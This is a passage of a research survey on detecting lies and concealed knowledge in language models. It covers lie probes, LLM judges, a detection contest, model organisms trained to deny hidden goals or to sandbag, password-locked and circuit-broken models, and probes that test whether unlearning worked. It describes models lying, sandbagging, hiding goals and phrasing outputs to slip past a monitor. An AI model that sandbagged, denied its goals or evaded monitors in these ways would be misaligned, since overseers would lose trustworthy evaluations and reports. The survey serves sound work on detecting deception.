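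Whether the character results count as failures depends on the definition of lying. von Klinski and colleagues call a reply a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, but an actor who recites a false line is not usually lying. The obedience results are harder to excuse, because nobody asked the model to play a part. The shortcut may also explain a mistake that Natarajan and colleagues describe. They prompted a model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the generic probe flagged its truthful answer about faulty software as deceptive.

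The last probe in the table was trained on simple true and false statements, including answers to prompts that demanded a wrong answer. The researchers labelled each answer by whether it was correct, not by whether the model was obeying an instruction to be honest. After that training, the probe's perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, but its results on the characters are more impressive. The most robust lie detector in this comparison in effect learned which answers the model treats as correct, so it is close to a recognition probe. Other shortcuts probably remain, since on Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

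Jayabahu shows why a low score does not mean that a model has hidden or lost the truth. In his game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a probe's training examples all come from conversations with allies, the true value and the answer that the game requires are always the same. Nothing in the labels determines which of the two the probe will learn. With a rival they are always opposite, so

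AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9b with rewards until it lied to a rival every time. On conversations with the rival, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have read a copy of the value from the prompt. Still, the truth could plainly be read from the activations, even where the first probe seemed to show the opposite.

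### Aletheia's Quest

Cadenza Labs and NDIF's *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the July 2026 contest mentioned earlier, offered $50,000 in prizes for detectors that generalise across models and ways of lying. It used the same definition of a lie as *Liars' Bench*. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for versions of Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron. In one track, teams could use only the conversation, further questions to the suspect model and a smaller trusted model as a judge. In the other, they could also read the suspect model's activations.

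The organisers supplied baseline detectors and two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. This table shows the average of the AUROCs that EleutherAI, one of the leading teams, published for the three model families.

| Detector | Reads the suspect's internals | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | No | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Baseline probe, averaged over the reply | Yes | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Baseline probe, follow-up question | Yes | 0.74 | 0.52 |
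| EleutherAI's judge | No | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's judge with internal signals | Yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |

EleutherAI's judge worked mainly by checking facts. It first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of plain claims. Finally, it decided twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options reversed the second time. For the other track, the team also showed the suspect its own conversation as if it were auditing someone else's, and measured how strongly it leaned towards "no" when asked whether the reply was accurate and honest.

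EleutherAI's linear probe played a small part, contributing only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no claims to check. It was trained to distinguish cases where a model obeyed an instruction to lie from cases where it stayed honest despite the same instruction. The probe could not tell these cases apart by detecting the instruction, but it could still do so by detecting obedience, because the models that lied were also the ones that obeyed.

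On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the validation data. SAIN scored about 0.97 in the track that allowed internal access, where EleutherAI had 0.945, and 0.95 in the other track, where EleutherAI had 0.926. It used a fine-tuned model, extensive prompting and a single pass through each conversation. The final ranking depended on hidden test data.

Some probes use activations from a different model than the one suspected of lying. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* takes them from the trusted judge, and Zhang and colleagues detected Gemini agents' false reports by running the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash. Such a probe can pick up what the second model detects in a reply, but it has no direct access to what the model that wrote the reply believed.

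After the contest, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets and significantly worse than chance on at least one. EleutherAI's judge didn't show this instability on the contest's factual lies because it could often answer the questions correctly itself. EleutherAI doubts that a judge will work as well when the suspect can answer questions that the judge can't, or when an agent misleads its user without making any claim that a judge can check.

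## Whether the model believes what it denies

When a lie probe scores badly, it may have missed the lies, or the replies that the researchers labelled as lies may not have been lies. A model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it says, so the quality of a lie detector test depends on the quality of the evidence about what the model believed.

Wrong labels can make a perfect probe look mediocre. Suppose the probe flags every real lie and clears every honest reply, but the model believed 40% of the statements researchers labelled as lies. The probe will flag 60% of the labelled lies and none of the honest replies, so its balanced accuracy will be 0.80. If the model believed a fraction q of the labelled lies, the best possible balanced accuracy is 1 − q/2.

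### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples needed to test a deception detector. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. To test a detector for this, researchers need replies they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

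It can be hard to tell strategy from reflex. A dog may learn that whining by the door gets it into the garden, and then whine when it doesn't need to go out. It misleads its owner, but it may have no idea what the owner believes. A poker player who bluffs acts on a guess about what her opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. Researchers can test this by changing what the other party seems to believe and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the whining is probably a habit.

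Some cases are hard to classify even when the training details are known. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may only have picked up a way of phrasing summaries. Smith and colleagues think the second is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

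Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as though it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly said no. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions themselves may have made the models suspicious. But a model that takes the scene for fiction isn't trying to deceive anyone. The same doubt applies to the insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to test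 their probes, because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers usually establish what a model believes in one context and assume it believes the same in another. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini "You are Qwen", they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. They conclude that the plain statement may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but honest. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character.

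### Testing for lies instead

Many researchers now test for lies rather than strategic deception, to avoid having to work out a model's goals. Smith and colleagues consider this promising but think it runs into similar problems. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a false statement.

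von Klinski and colleagues settle the question of role-play by definition. They ask the ordinary assistant each question five times, with no incentive to lie, and treat a consistent answer as the model's default belief. Anything that contradicts it counts as a lie, even in character, because a user who reads it is exposed to the same false information. They can then ask whether the default belief is still detectable while the model plays someone who disagrees. Their own probe could tell true answers from false ones after the same character's prompt, which suggests that it is. So a prompt to be a flat-earther does not seem to erase what a model knows about the Earth. That is weaker evidence about beliefs such as "I am Gemini", which have much less support in a model's training data.

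Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it has that belief. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. A model that only talks also gives us little evidence of what it believes. If it says one thing today and the opposite tomorrow, we can't tell from those statements which one it believes, if either. Smith and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about agents, whose actions can contradict their words.

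### Models that show their belief before denying it

Cooney and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in seven families of model organisms with publicly available weights. For three of the families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The developers of one set of sandbagging models wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". For another three families, there was some evidence of belief, but a learned habit could also explain it. One of these models, for example, gives hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data. It may know the word, or it may have learned only which hints to give.

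The best evidence that a model believes what it denies came from models that assume the user's gender but deny knowing it, like some in *Liars' Bench*. But Cooney and colleagues found that the original version meant to assume a female user still treated the user as a man in 23% of new situations.

Many model organisms are built on Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the unmodified model about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have. It falsely confessed to each in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. They also had another model check the answer key behind Llama's replies to hazardous questions in *Liars' Bench*. The checker disagreed with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. Some of those disagreements may be the checker's own mistakes, but manual spot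 checks also found many errors in the underlying questions.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms of their own, using seven hidden behaviours and two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One of the 14 combinations did not lie consistently. The behaviours included inventing citations about AI safety and deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. For each behaviour, they wrote instructions describing it and had the ordinary model follow them while answering about 2,000 questions. A second model tidied up the transcripts. The researchers discarded any transcript whose written reasoning did not clearly show the belief, and trained the model on the rest with the instructions removed.

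The resulting models reason openly about a fact and then deny it. When a user asks one of these models whether it thinks the user is male or female, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this. It then tells the user that it has no information about their gender.

A model might learn to write such reasoning by rote. Cooney and colleagues therefore gave the models new tasks in which the belief mattered but the question did not mention it. When the user asks for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", for example, the model has to choose between the masculine "content" and the feminine "contente". The gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of these tasks with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. Many of the tasks can be answered without using the belief, so even a model that firmly held it would not score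 100%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on these models and on models that they had only prompted to lie. The first is Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. The second is the follow-up probe, which is applied to the model's answer to "did you lie?". The third classifies the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" when it is asked 50 unrelated questions after its reply. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning as well as its reply.

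The prompted lies were answers to trivia questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across the 31 models, the rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and the model's capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The trained lies came only from the two Qwen models, so nobody knows whether accuracy also rises with capability for trained lies. The table gives balanced accuracies.

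| Detector | Prompted lies, median | Prompted lies, the two Qwen models | Trained lies, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.95 and 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.93 and 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.95 | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.82 |

Part of the fall comes from badly placed thresholds. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had a balanced accuracy close to chance on the trained lies, but its median AUROC was still 0.75, the same as the follow-up probe's.

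The cause of the fall also differs between detectors. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the written instructions for the gender secret, without any training. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted denials, so the training seems to have weakened it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and the unrelated questions were near chance even with the prompt, so they already failed on this kind of lie without the training.

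The low score is probably not entirely due to models believing what they said. A perfect detector would score as low as 0.65 only if the models sincerely believed 70% of their supposed lies. That seems unlikely, because they stated the contrary belief in their reasoning and usually acted on it in new tasks.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a lie detector. As one auditing tool among many, it could be useful even if it responded to misbehaviour in general. It would have to be far more reliable to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". They conclude that current detectors cannot support such claims.

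### The circle in checking a belief

To build a test for lie detectors, researchers must show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. Because of it, they can only include lies that some method has already exposed. The test would leave out any lie about a belief that never showed in the model's reasoning, its actions or its answers in other contexts.

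The judge scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues say its advantage comes partly from how they chose the models. They selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. The other detectors may also benefit, though less directly, if beliefs that are easy to find in one way tend to be easy to find in others, which Cooney and colleagues regard as an open question. If so, even the low scores in the table overstate how well the detectors would find better-hidden beliefs.

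They describe three sources of evidence for what a model believes, and each has a weakness. The model's behaviour in other contexts may not show what it believes while it is lying. Evidence from activations could be misleading in the same way as the detector being tested. And a model's training history shows what its developers tried to teach it, which it may not have learned.

### Starting from lies that anyone can check

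Hollinsworth and colleagues have the best reply so far. They accept that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something, and count a model as believing a statement if it meets any one of three criteria:

- **Evidence in the conversation.** The preceding text clearly supports the statement. If a tool reports that a test failed, an agent that has read the report believes that the test failed.
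- **A neutral answer.** The model makes the statement when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and contradicts it only after researchers add some pressure or incentive.
- **Training.** The model did well on training data that it could not have mastered without absorbing the statement.

A lie is called contextual if a reader could detect it from the conversation alone, as when an agent reports a failed test as a success. It is called introspective if the reader would also have to know something about the model, as when a model denies a goal it acquired in training.

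FIBS, short for Falsehoods in Broad Settings, is a dataset of contextual lies and honest replies, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In about three-quarters of them, the researchers took an existing conversation and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both honest and dishonest replies include "Yes" and "No" answers, so a probe can't tell from the answer alone whether it is a lie. The researchers estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong. However, the dataset is largely artificial, and other models wrote nearly all of the text that the probes learn from.

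This design is less circular because the training labels come from comparing a statement with the text before it, which doesn't require guessing what the model believes. If a probe trained on these examples also detects introspective lies, which can't be identified from the text, it has probably learned something about belief.

The first criterion does not remove the problem of role-play. The secret service agent's reply to the President counts as a lie under it, because the prompt mentions the breach, and FIBS includes examples adapted from MASK. The agents in Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests also read in their instructions that they are "helping us to stress-test our safety systems". A false report from such an agent may not resemble one from an agent that really wants to deceive its user. The other two criteria are open to Smith and colleagues' objections that added pressure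 may change a belief and that training may fail to instil one.

### Eight hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. They asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have, then removed the written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The table compares their most complex probe with a much simpler method, which measures how strongly the model leans towards "No" rather than "Yes" as its answer.

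| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, model's own yes/no | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud company, Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
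| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The last two columns use thresholds that flag at most 2% of each model's honest denials. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, but at these thresholds it caught 94% of the lies from the Bird Labs model and about half or fewer from each of the others.

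On the seven shared models, the probe's median AUROC is 0.90, compared with the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported for their follow-up probe. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different questions and honest replies. With the reasoning left in, the median rises to 0.94, but the reasoning often states the goal. Still, the improvement suggests that the earlier detectors missed real lies.

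The yes/no method did about as well as the probe overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908, so on these models the probe adds little to the model's own output probabilities. Smith and colleagues had warned that models trained to lie often do little to hide it, and that asking them can therefore work very well. A model that hid its lies better might evade only the yes/no method, which would give the probe an advantage, or it might evade both. Neither team trained models to evade the detectors.

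This stage is also circular. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a false denial only if a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged it, so these too are lies that another method had already caught.

### When a missed lie may not be a lie

The probe did worst on the model that fails maths questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone simply asks about it. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is trained to underperform, whereas other models write that they know or do something. A language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations also did worst on these denials, catching only 6% of them. When the researchers had the model answer a maths question wrongly before asking about its goal, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

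The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The wrong maths answer may have reminded the model of its goal, but it also put a wrong answer in the conversation, which makes the lie more like the contextual ones in the probe's training data. The monitor had also flagged the model's reasoning before each of these denials. If stated reasoning is good enough evidence of belief to label the other models' lies, it should be good enough here. A lie detector becomes impossible to refute if its developers can explain each miss by saying that the model did not believe it was lying. To rule that out, they would have to decide what counts as belief before seeing the probe's scores.

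The Bird Labs model is a better example of a denial that may be sincere, because Hollinsworth and colleagues designed it that way. One line in its instructions identifies the user as an enterprise customer or a free user. The model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers about graphics chips to enterprise customers but never to free users, because the researchers had trained it to behave like the original model with free users. It denied having a hidden goal to both groups. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users, with an AUROC of 0.75.

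Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona that talks to free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. It resembles Bob, the persona in Anthropic's example who can honestly deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. If they are right, the probe made no mistake, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would conclude that it had no hidden goal. They warn that a probe may find no sign of danger in a model whose harmful persona is inactive during the test.

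### Whether a recognition test needs the same proof

A recognition test avoids some of these difficulties because the auditor does not have to determine whether a wrong answer was strategic, reflexive or part of a role. It might even detect knowledge that the model's current persona does not use. The Bird Labs model had a password meant to make it reveal its goal only to enterprise customers. In one of 100 trials with a free user, it recited the Bird Labs instructions anyway, so the model still had the information. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not run a recognition test on it.

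To measure how well a recognition test works, however, researchers still need to establish what the model knows. Dingeto's standard is a correct answer given under no pressure to conceal it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' neutral answer is the same kind of evidence, which Cooney and colleagues also used for their prompted lies. Lie probes and recognition probes can therefore rely on the same evidence of knowledge for ordinary facts. A model's beliefs about its own goals are the hardest to establish, and a recognition test for a hidden goal would face the same difficulty.

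A model's answers can also understate what it knows. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a very small Qwen model that had to judge whether items were valid. It answered "yes" to all 1,200, half of which were invalid, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid items with an AUROC of 0.964. A researcher relying on its answers alone would have concluded that the model could not tell them apart. If a recognition study wrongly counts such questions as unknown, the probe will seem to recognise answers that the model does not know, and the gap between known and unknown questions will look smaller than it is.

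The recognition test has one advantage here, because an auditor can look up the right answer to a chemistry question without knowing what the model believes. If a probe picks the right answer from four well-matched options on 70 of 100 new questions, when guessing would give about 25, the model's activations must carry information about the answers. But when a lie probe flags a denial of a hidden goal, the auditor has no independent source for checking whether the probe is right.

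That advantage applies only to positive results. If the probe picks the right answer no more often than chance, the model may lack the knowledge or the probe may be unable to detect it. To tell which, the auditor needs evidence that the probe works on things this model does know.

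## A recognition test inside a language model

Dingeto modelled the Probe of Internal Recognition on the concealed information test. The language model receives a question with one correct answer and several foils. The probe then compares the model's activations at each option, as an examiner compares a suspect's responses to a coat, a drawer and a safe. Dingeto wants to distinguish a model that withholds an answer from one that is unable to give it.

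### How the probe picks an answer

Dingeto starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. At one layer, he takes the activations at the last token of each option. For each question, he subtracts the average vector of the foils from the vector of the correct option. He then averages these differences over all the questions:

w = average of (x_correct − average of x_foils)

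The result, w, is the recognition direction. To score option j of a new question, the probe projects its activations onto this direction, with the numbers in w as the weights:

rⱼ = w · xⱼ

The option with the highest score counts as the answer the model recognises. If the model gives answer y, the divergence score is

D = (highest score) − r_y

D is zero when the model gives the answer it recognises, and large when it strongly recognises one option but gives another.

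Suppose the vectors contain only two numbers and the recognition direction is (2, 1). We ask the model which gas plants absorb in photosynthesis, and it answers "nitrogen".

| Option | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Carbon dioxide | (2.5, 1) | 6 |
| Nitrogen | (0.5, 1) | 2 |
| Helium | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 |

The probe picks carbon dioxide, and D is 6 − 2 = 4. For a model with no information about plants, the scores might be 2.5, 2.8, 2 and 2.4. The probe would still pick carbon dioxide, because it always picks an answer, but D would be only 0.8.

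As in the human test, the foils provide a baseline. If the topic of biology added (1, 1) to all four vectors, every score would rise by 3, but the probe's choice and the divergence score would stay the same. A lie probe that scores a single reply has no foils to compare it with, so a shift caused by the topic could change its result.

In some models, a few numbers in each vector are so large that they outweigh the rest. Dingeto corrects for this by putting every number on a common scale before computing the scores. On Google's Gemma 3, this raised the probe's accuracy from 0.389 to 0.735.

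### Reading the belief or reversing the output

A probe can find the right answer without reading what the model believes. If a question has two options and the model always lies, the probe can predict which option the model will give and pick the other. Dingeto found that a probe could score 0.985 this way. The same probe would be wrong almost every time on an honest model.

He used questions with more than two options, so that ruling out the model's answer doesn't settle which option is correct. He also found the recognition direction using only honest answers and then tested it on concealed ones, where a probe that follows the model's output will give the wrong answer. The two-option probe did no better than chance on this test, but the recognition probe still found the concealed answers.

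That result could have been different. In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained only on honest conversations with allies tracked the required answer rather than the truth when the model lied to a rival.

Mallen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 on their own models, which made errors whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob", such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. They trained probes only on prompts that mentioned "Alice", which the models answered truthfully, and tested the probes on prompts that mentioned Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the Bob questions were also harder than the training questions. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

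A probe might also detect something that plays no part in how the model answers. To check this, Dingeto added a multiple of the recognition direction to gemma-2-9b's activations at the tokens of a wrong option. The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when he added random directions instead. Larger multiples had more effect. Adding the direction associated with outputting the option's letter had no effect, so the recognition direction isn't just the direction for outputting that letter. In the same test, Microsoft's phi-4 chose the wrong option 12.2% of the time.

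This is good evidence that the direction can influence the answer. But the direction did not do so about four times in five, and Dingeto could not establish that the model needs it to answer correctly. The experiment also doesn't show that the direction represents knowledge in particular, because a direction that represented how suitable an option seemed, for whatever reason, might have the same effect.

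### Models trained to hide what they know

Dingeto instructed eight models to answer wrongly. The probe's accuracy in these models was 0.70 to 0.87, at least 0.40 higher than on questions whose answers the model did not know. On those questions it scored 0.28 to 0.40, above the 0.25 expected from guessing, so a false positive is more likely than the simple formula for the human test would predict.

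Instructing a model to answer wrongly is a mild form of concealment because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Dingeto therefore trained a version of gemma-2-9b to answer correctly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model answered exam questions wrongly, but the probe still found the concealed answers with 0.85 accuracy, compared with 0.30 for unknown questions.

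He trained another version to imitate a weaker model, which is closer to how a model might sandbag without looking suspicious. The probe's accuracy was only 0.63 on the concealed answers (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.74), compared with 0.34 on unknown questions. The first figure is imprecise but clearly above the baseline.

He also tested two models that other researchers had built, which made for a fairer trial of the method. One was password-locked, meaning that it shows certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024). The other was circuit-broken. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), developers make this kind of model by further training a password-locked one so that its internal representations also differ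 when the password is missing. They expect this to make the hidden capability harder to recover.

The probe scored 0.93 on the password-locked model and 0.90 on the circuit-broken one, compared with about 0.30 on unknown questions. The second result is more impressive because circuit breaking alters the activations the probe reads. A developer who saw the circuit-broken model fail every question might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

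### Flagging a concealed answer

These accuracies come from questions where Dingeto already knew the model was concealing the answer. An auditor would instead have a set of wrong answers, some given to conceal what the model knows and others given by mistake, and would use the divergence score to tell them apart.

To test this, Dingeto counted a question as known only if the original model, before any training to sandbag, answered it correctly in every rotation of the answer options. With four options, a model guessing at random would pass about once in 256 attempts, and a model that always chose the first option would never pass. The "known" group is therefore reliable, but the "unknown" group may include partly known questions, which would make the two groups harder to separate.

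The table gives the AUROC for separating concealed answers from unknown ones. The text-only baseline uses the wording of the options. The behavioural baseline uses features of the model's output, such as its confidence.

| Model | Probe | Text only | Behaviour | Probe and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to sandbag without a trigger | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | Not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
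| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The probe does modestly better than behaviour alone, but no better on the circuit-broken model. Combining the two works best, so the activations contain information that the output lacks.

Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the human tests, a test with an AUROC of 0.718 would catch about 20% of concealed answers while wrongly flagging 5% of unknown ones. With an AUROC of 0.892, it would catch about 54%. Even the higher rate is too low to support a confident judgement about one answer. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is sandbagging at all could pool results from many questions, and so would need less accuracy on each.

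Behavioural detection does well here partly because the password-locked and circuit-broken models give their wrong answers with low confidence. To test confident concealment, Dingeto told gemma-2-9b to conceal answers and grouped its replies by confidence. As confidence rose, the behavioural detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the probe's stayed near 0.95. The test involved only one model, and the task was easier than the one in the table, because the detectors had to separate concealed answers from honest answers to the same questions rather than from answers to questions the model didn't know. Still, a model that was good at sandbagging would presumably give its wrong answers confidently, and the probe seems most useful in that case.

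Even when nothing is being hidden, it is important to compare a probe with the model's output probabilities as well as its answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested a small Qwen model that always answered "yes". The probe's AUROC was 0.964, but the gap between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" did almost as well, at 0.887. In a larger Qwen model, the figures were 0.989 and 0.980. Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden could be read from the output probabilities.

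### Questions without listed answers

For open questions, Dingeto builds the list of options by sampling the model's own answers, both when it is concealing and when a prompt or trigger makes it answer properly. He keeps the distinct answers, writes each one after the question, and reads the activations at the answer's last token.

He tried this on trivia questions. When an honest model had produced both right and wrong answers to a question, the probe picked the correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 42% by chance and 56% for choosing the answer the model gave most consistently. For a model trained to sandbag, the probe scored 0.74, but a method that used only the text of the candidate answers scored 0.68. The probe added little because the correct answer to a trivia question is often the one that looks most relevant.

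The divergence score doesn't work well here, because a list built from the model's own answers nearly always contains something it recognises. Dingeto instead used the highest score on the list, on the theory that a model that knows the answer should recognise one candidate strongly. That score separated concealed from unknown answers with an AUROC of 0.776, 0.123 higher than a behavioural baseline.

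An auditor may find it hard to build the list. If the model gives the correct answer only when the prompt contains a secret trigger, an auditor who knows the trigger can use it to ask the question and doesn't need the list. Without the trigger, the correct answer may never appear among the samples. Even with honest models, Gekhman and colleagues found questions for which the correct answer never appeared in 1,000 samples.

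### How much the method still needs

Dingeto calls the probe "reference-free" because it requires neither a separate model trusted to be honest nor a collection of statements labelled true or false. It still requires questions that the model is known to answer correctly, and therefore an answer key.

Ten such questions were enough for the probe to find 82% of gemma-2-9b's concealed answers, and using up to 160 made no real difference. The questions also don't have to cover the suspicious topic. A direction found with general exam questions scored 0.803 on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

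Dingeto also tried to find the direction without labels. He subtracted the average vector for each question's options from the vector for each option, then looked for the directions in which the resulting vectors varied most. He still used labels to choose among these candidate directions. This method scored 0.812 on the general exam questions and 0.788 on hazardous cybersecurity, compared with 0.825 and 0.854 for the ordinary method.

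The divergence detector is stricter in that it requires a version of the model from before the sandbagging or unlearning. A model that sandbags may never give the honest answers needed to find the direction, so Dingeto finds it in the earlier version and then applies it to the later version's activations.

Developers who have just carried out unlearning will have that earlier version, as will someone checking whether a third party has tampered with a public model. But if a model learned to sandbag during its ordinary training, there may be no earlier version that can answer the questions and does so honestly. An auditor could instead try to find the direction using harmless questions that the suspect model answers honestly. The transfer from exam questions to hazardous ones makes this plausible, but it would need testing on models that sandbag only on dangerous topics.

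Finally, a model trained against the probe can defeat it.

### Concealed or erased

Dingeto's most useful claim is that the probe can show whether unlearning has worked. He counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the model's weights, and as erased if none can. He tested two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO. RMU pushes the model's activations on the unwanted topic towards a random direction. NPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability than the original model did.

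| Model and method | Recognition before | Recognition after | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b, RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RMU, biology | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO, biology | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

After unlearning, the probe did little or no better than it did on questions the models had never been able to answer. In a third model, Zephyr, recognition fell less completely, from 0.91 to 0.46 with RMU and to 0.51 with NPO.

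An auditor can check whether unlearning has broken the probe by testing it on other topics. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition on that topic fell to 0.34, below the 0.42 for unknown questions. The probe still worked on biology and chemistry, but recognition fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry, so the unlearning had affected more than its target.

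A high score after unlearning is strong evidence that the knowledge remains, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it is gone. This is especially true after RMU, which disrupts the activations the probe uses, so we would expect a low score even if the model's weights still contained the information.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested the weights more directly. They applied unlearning methods, including RMU, to sets of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the facts are independent, any recovery on the remaining facts must come from information still in the weights. For facts learned in the model's original training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the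 same retraining.

Dingeto accepts that retraining can restore some unlearned knowledge, but says his definition of erasure concerns only what can be recovered without retraining. Deeb and Roger also cite work in which handwritten jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, extracted harmful information from RMU models. Jailbreaks don't change the weights, so by Dingeto's definition that knowledge was concealed, even though RMU is his clearest example of erasure.

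A more powerful readout may also find knowledge that a linear probe misses. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to write out answers from a model's activations at each layer. In one example, an unlearned model gave the year of a stag party as 2004, while the decoder at an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. The decoders also recovered substantial hazardous knowledge from an RMU model in which linear probes had found little. However, they were trained on other questions from the same sets, so some of their success may come from what they learned in training. Running the same procedure on a model that had never seen the material would show how much of it does.

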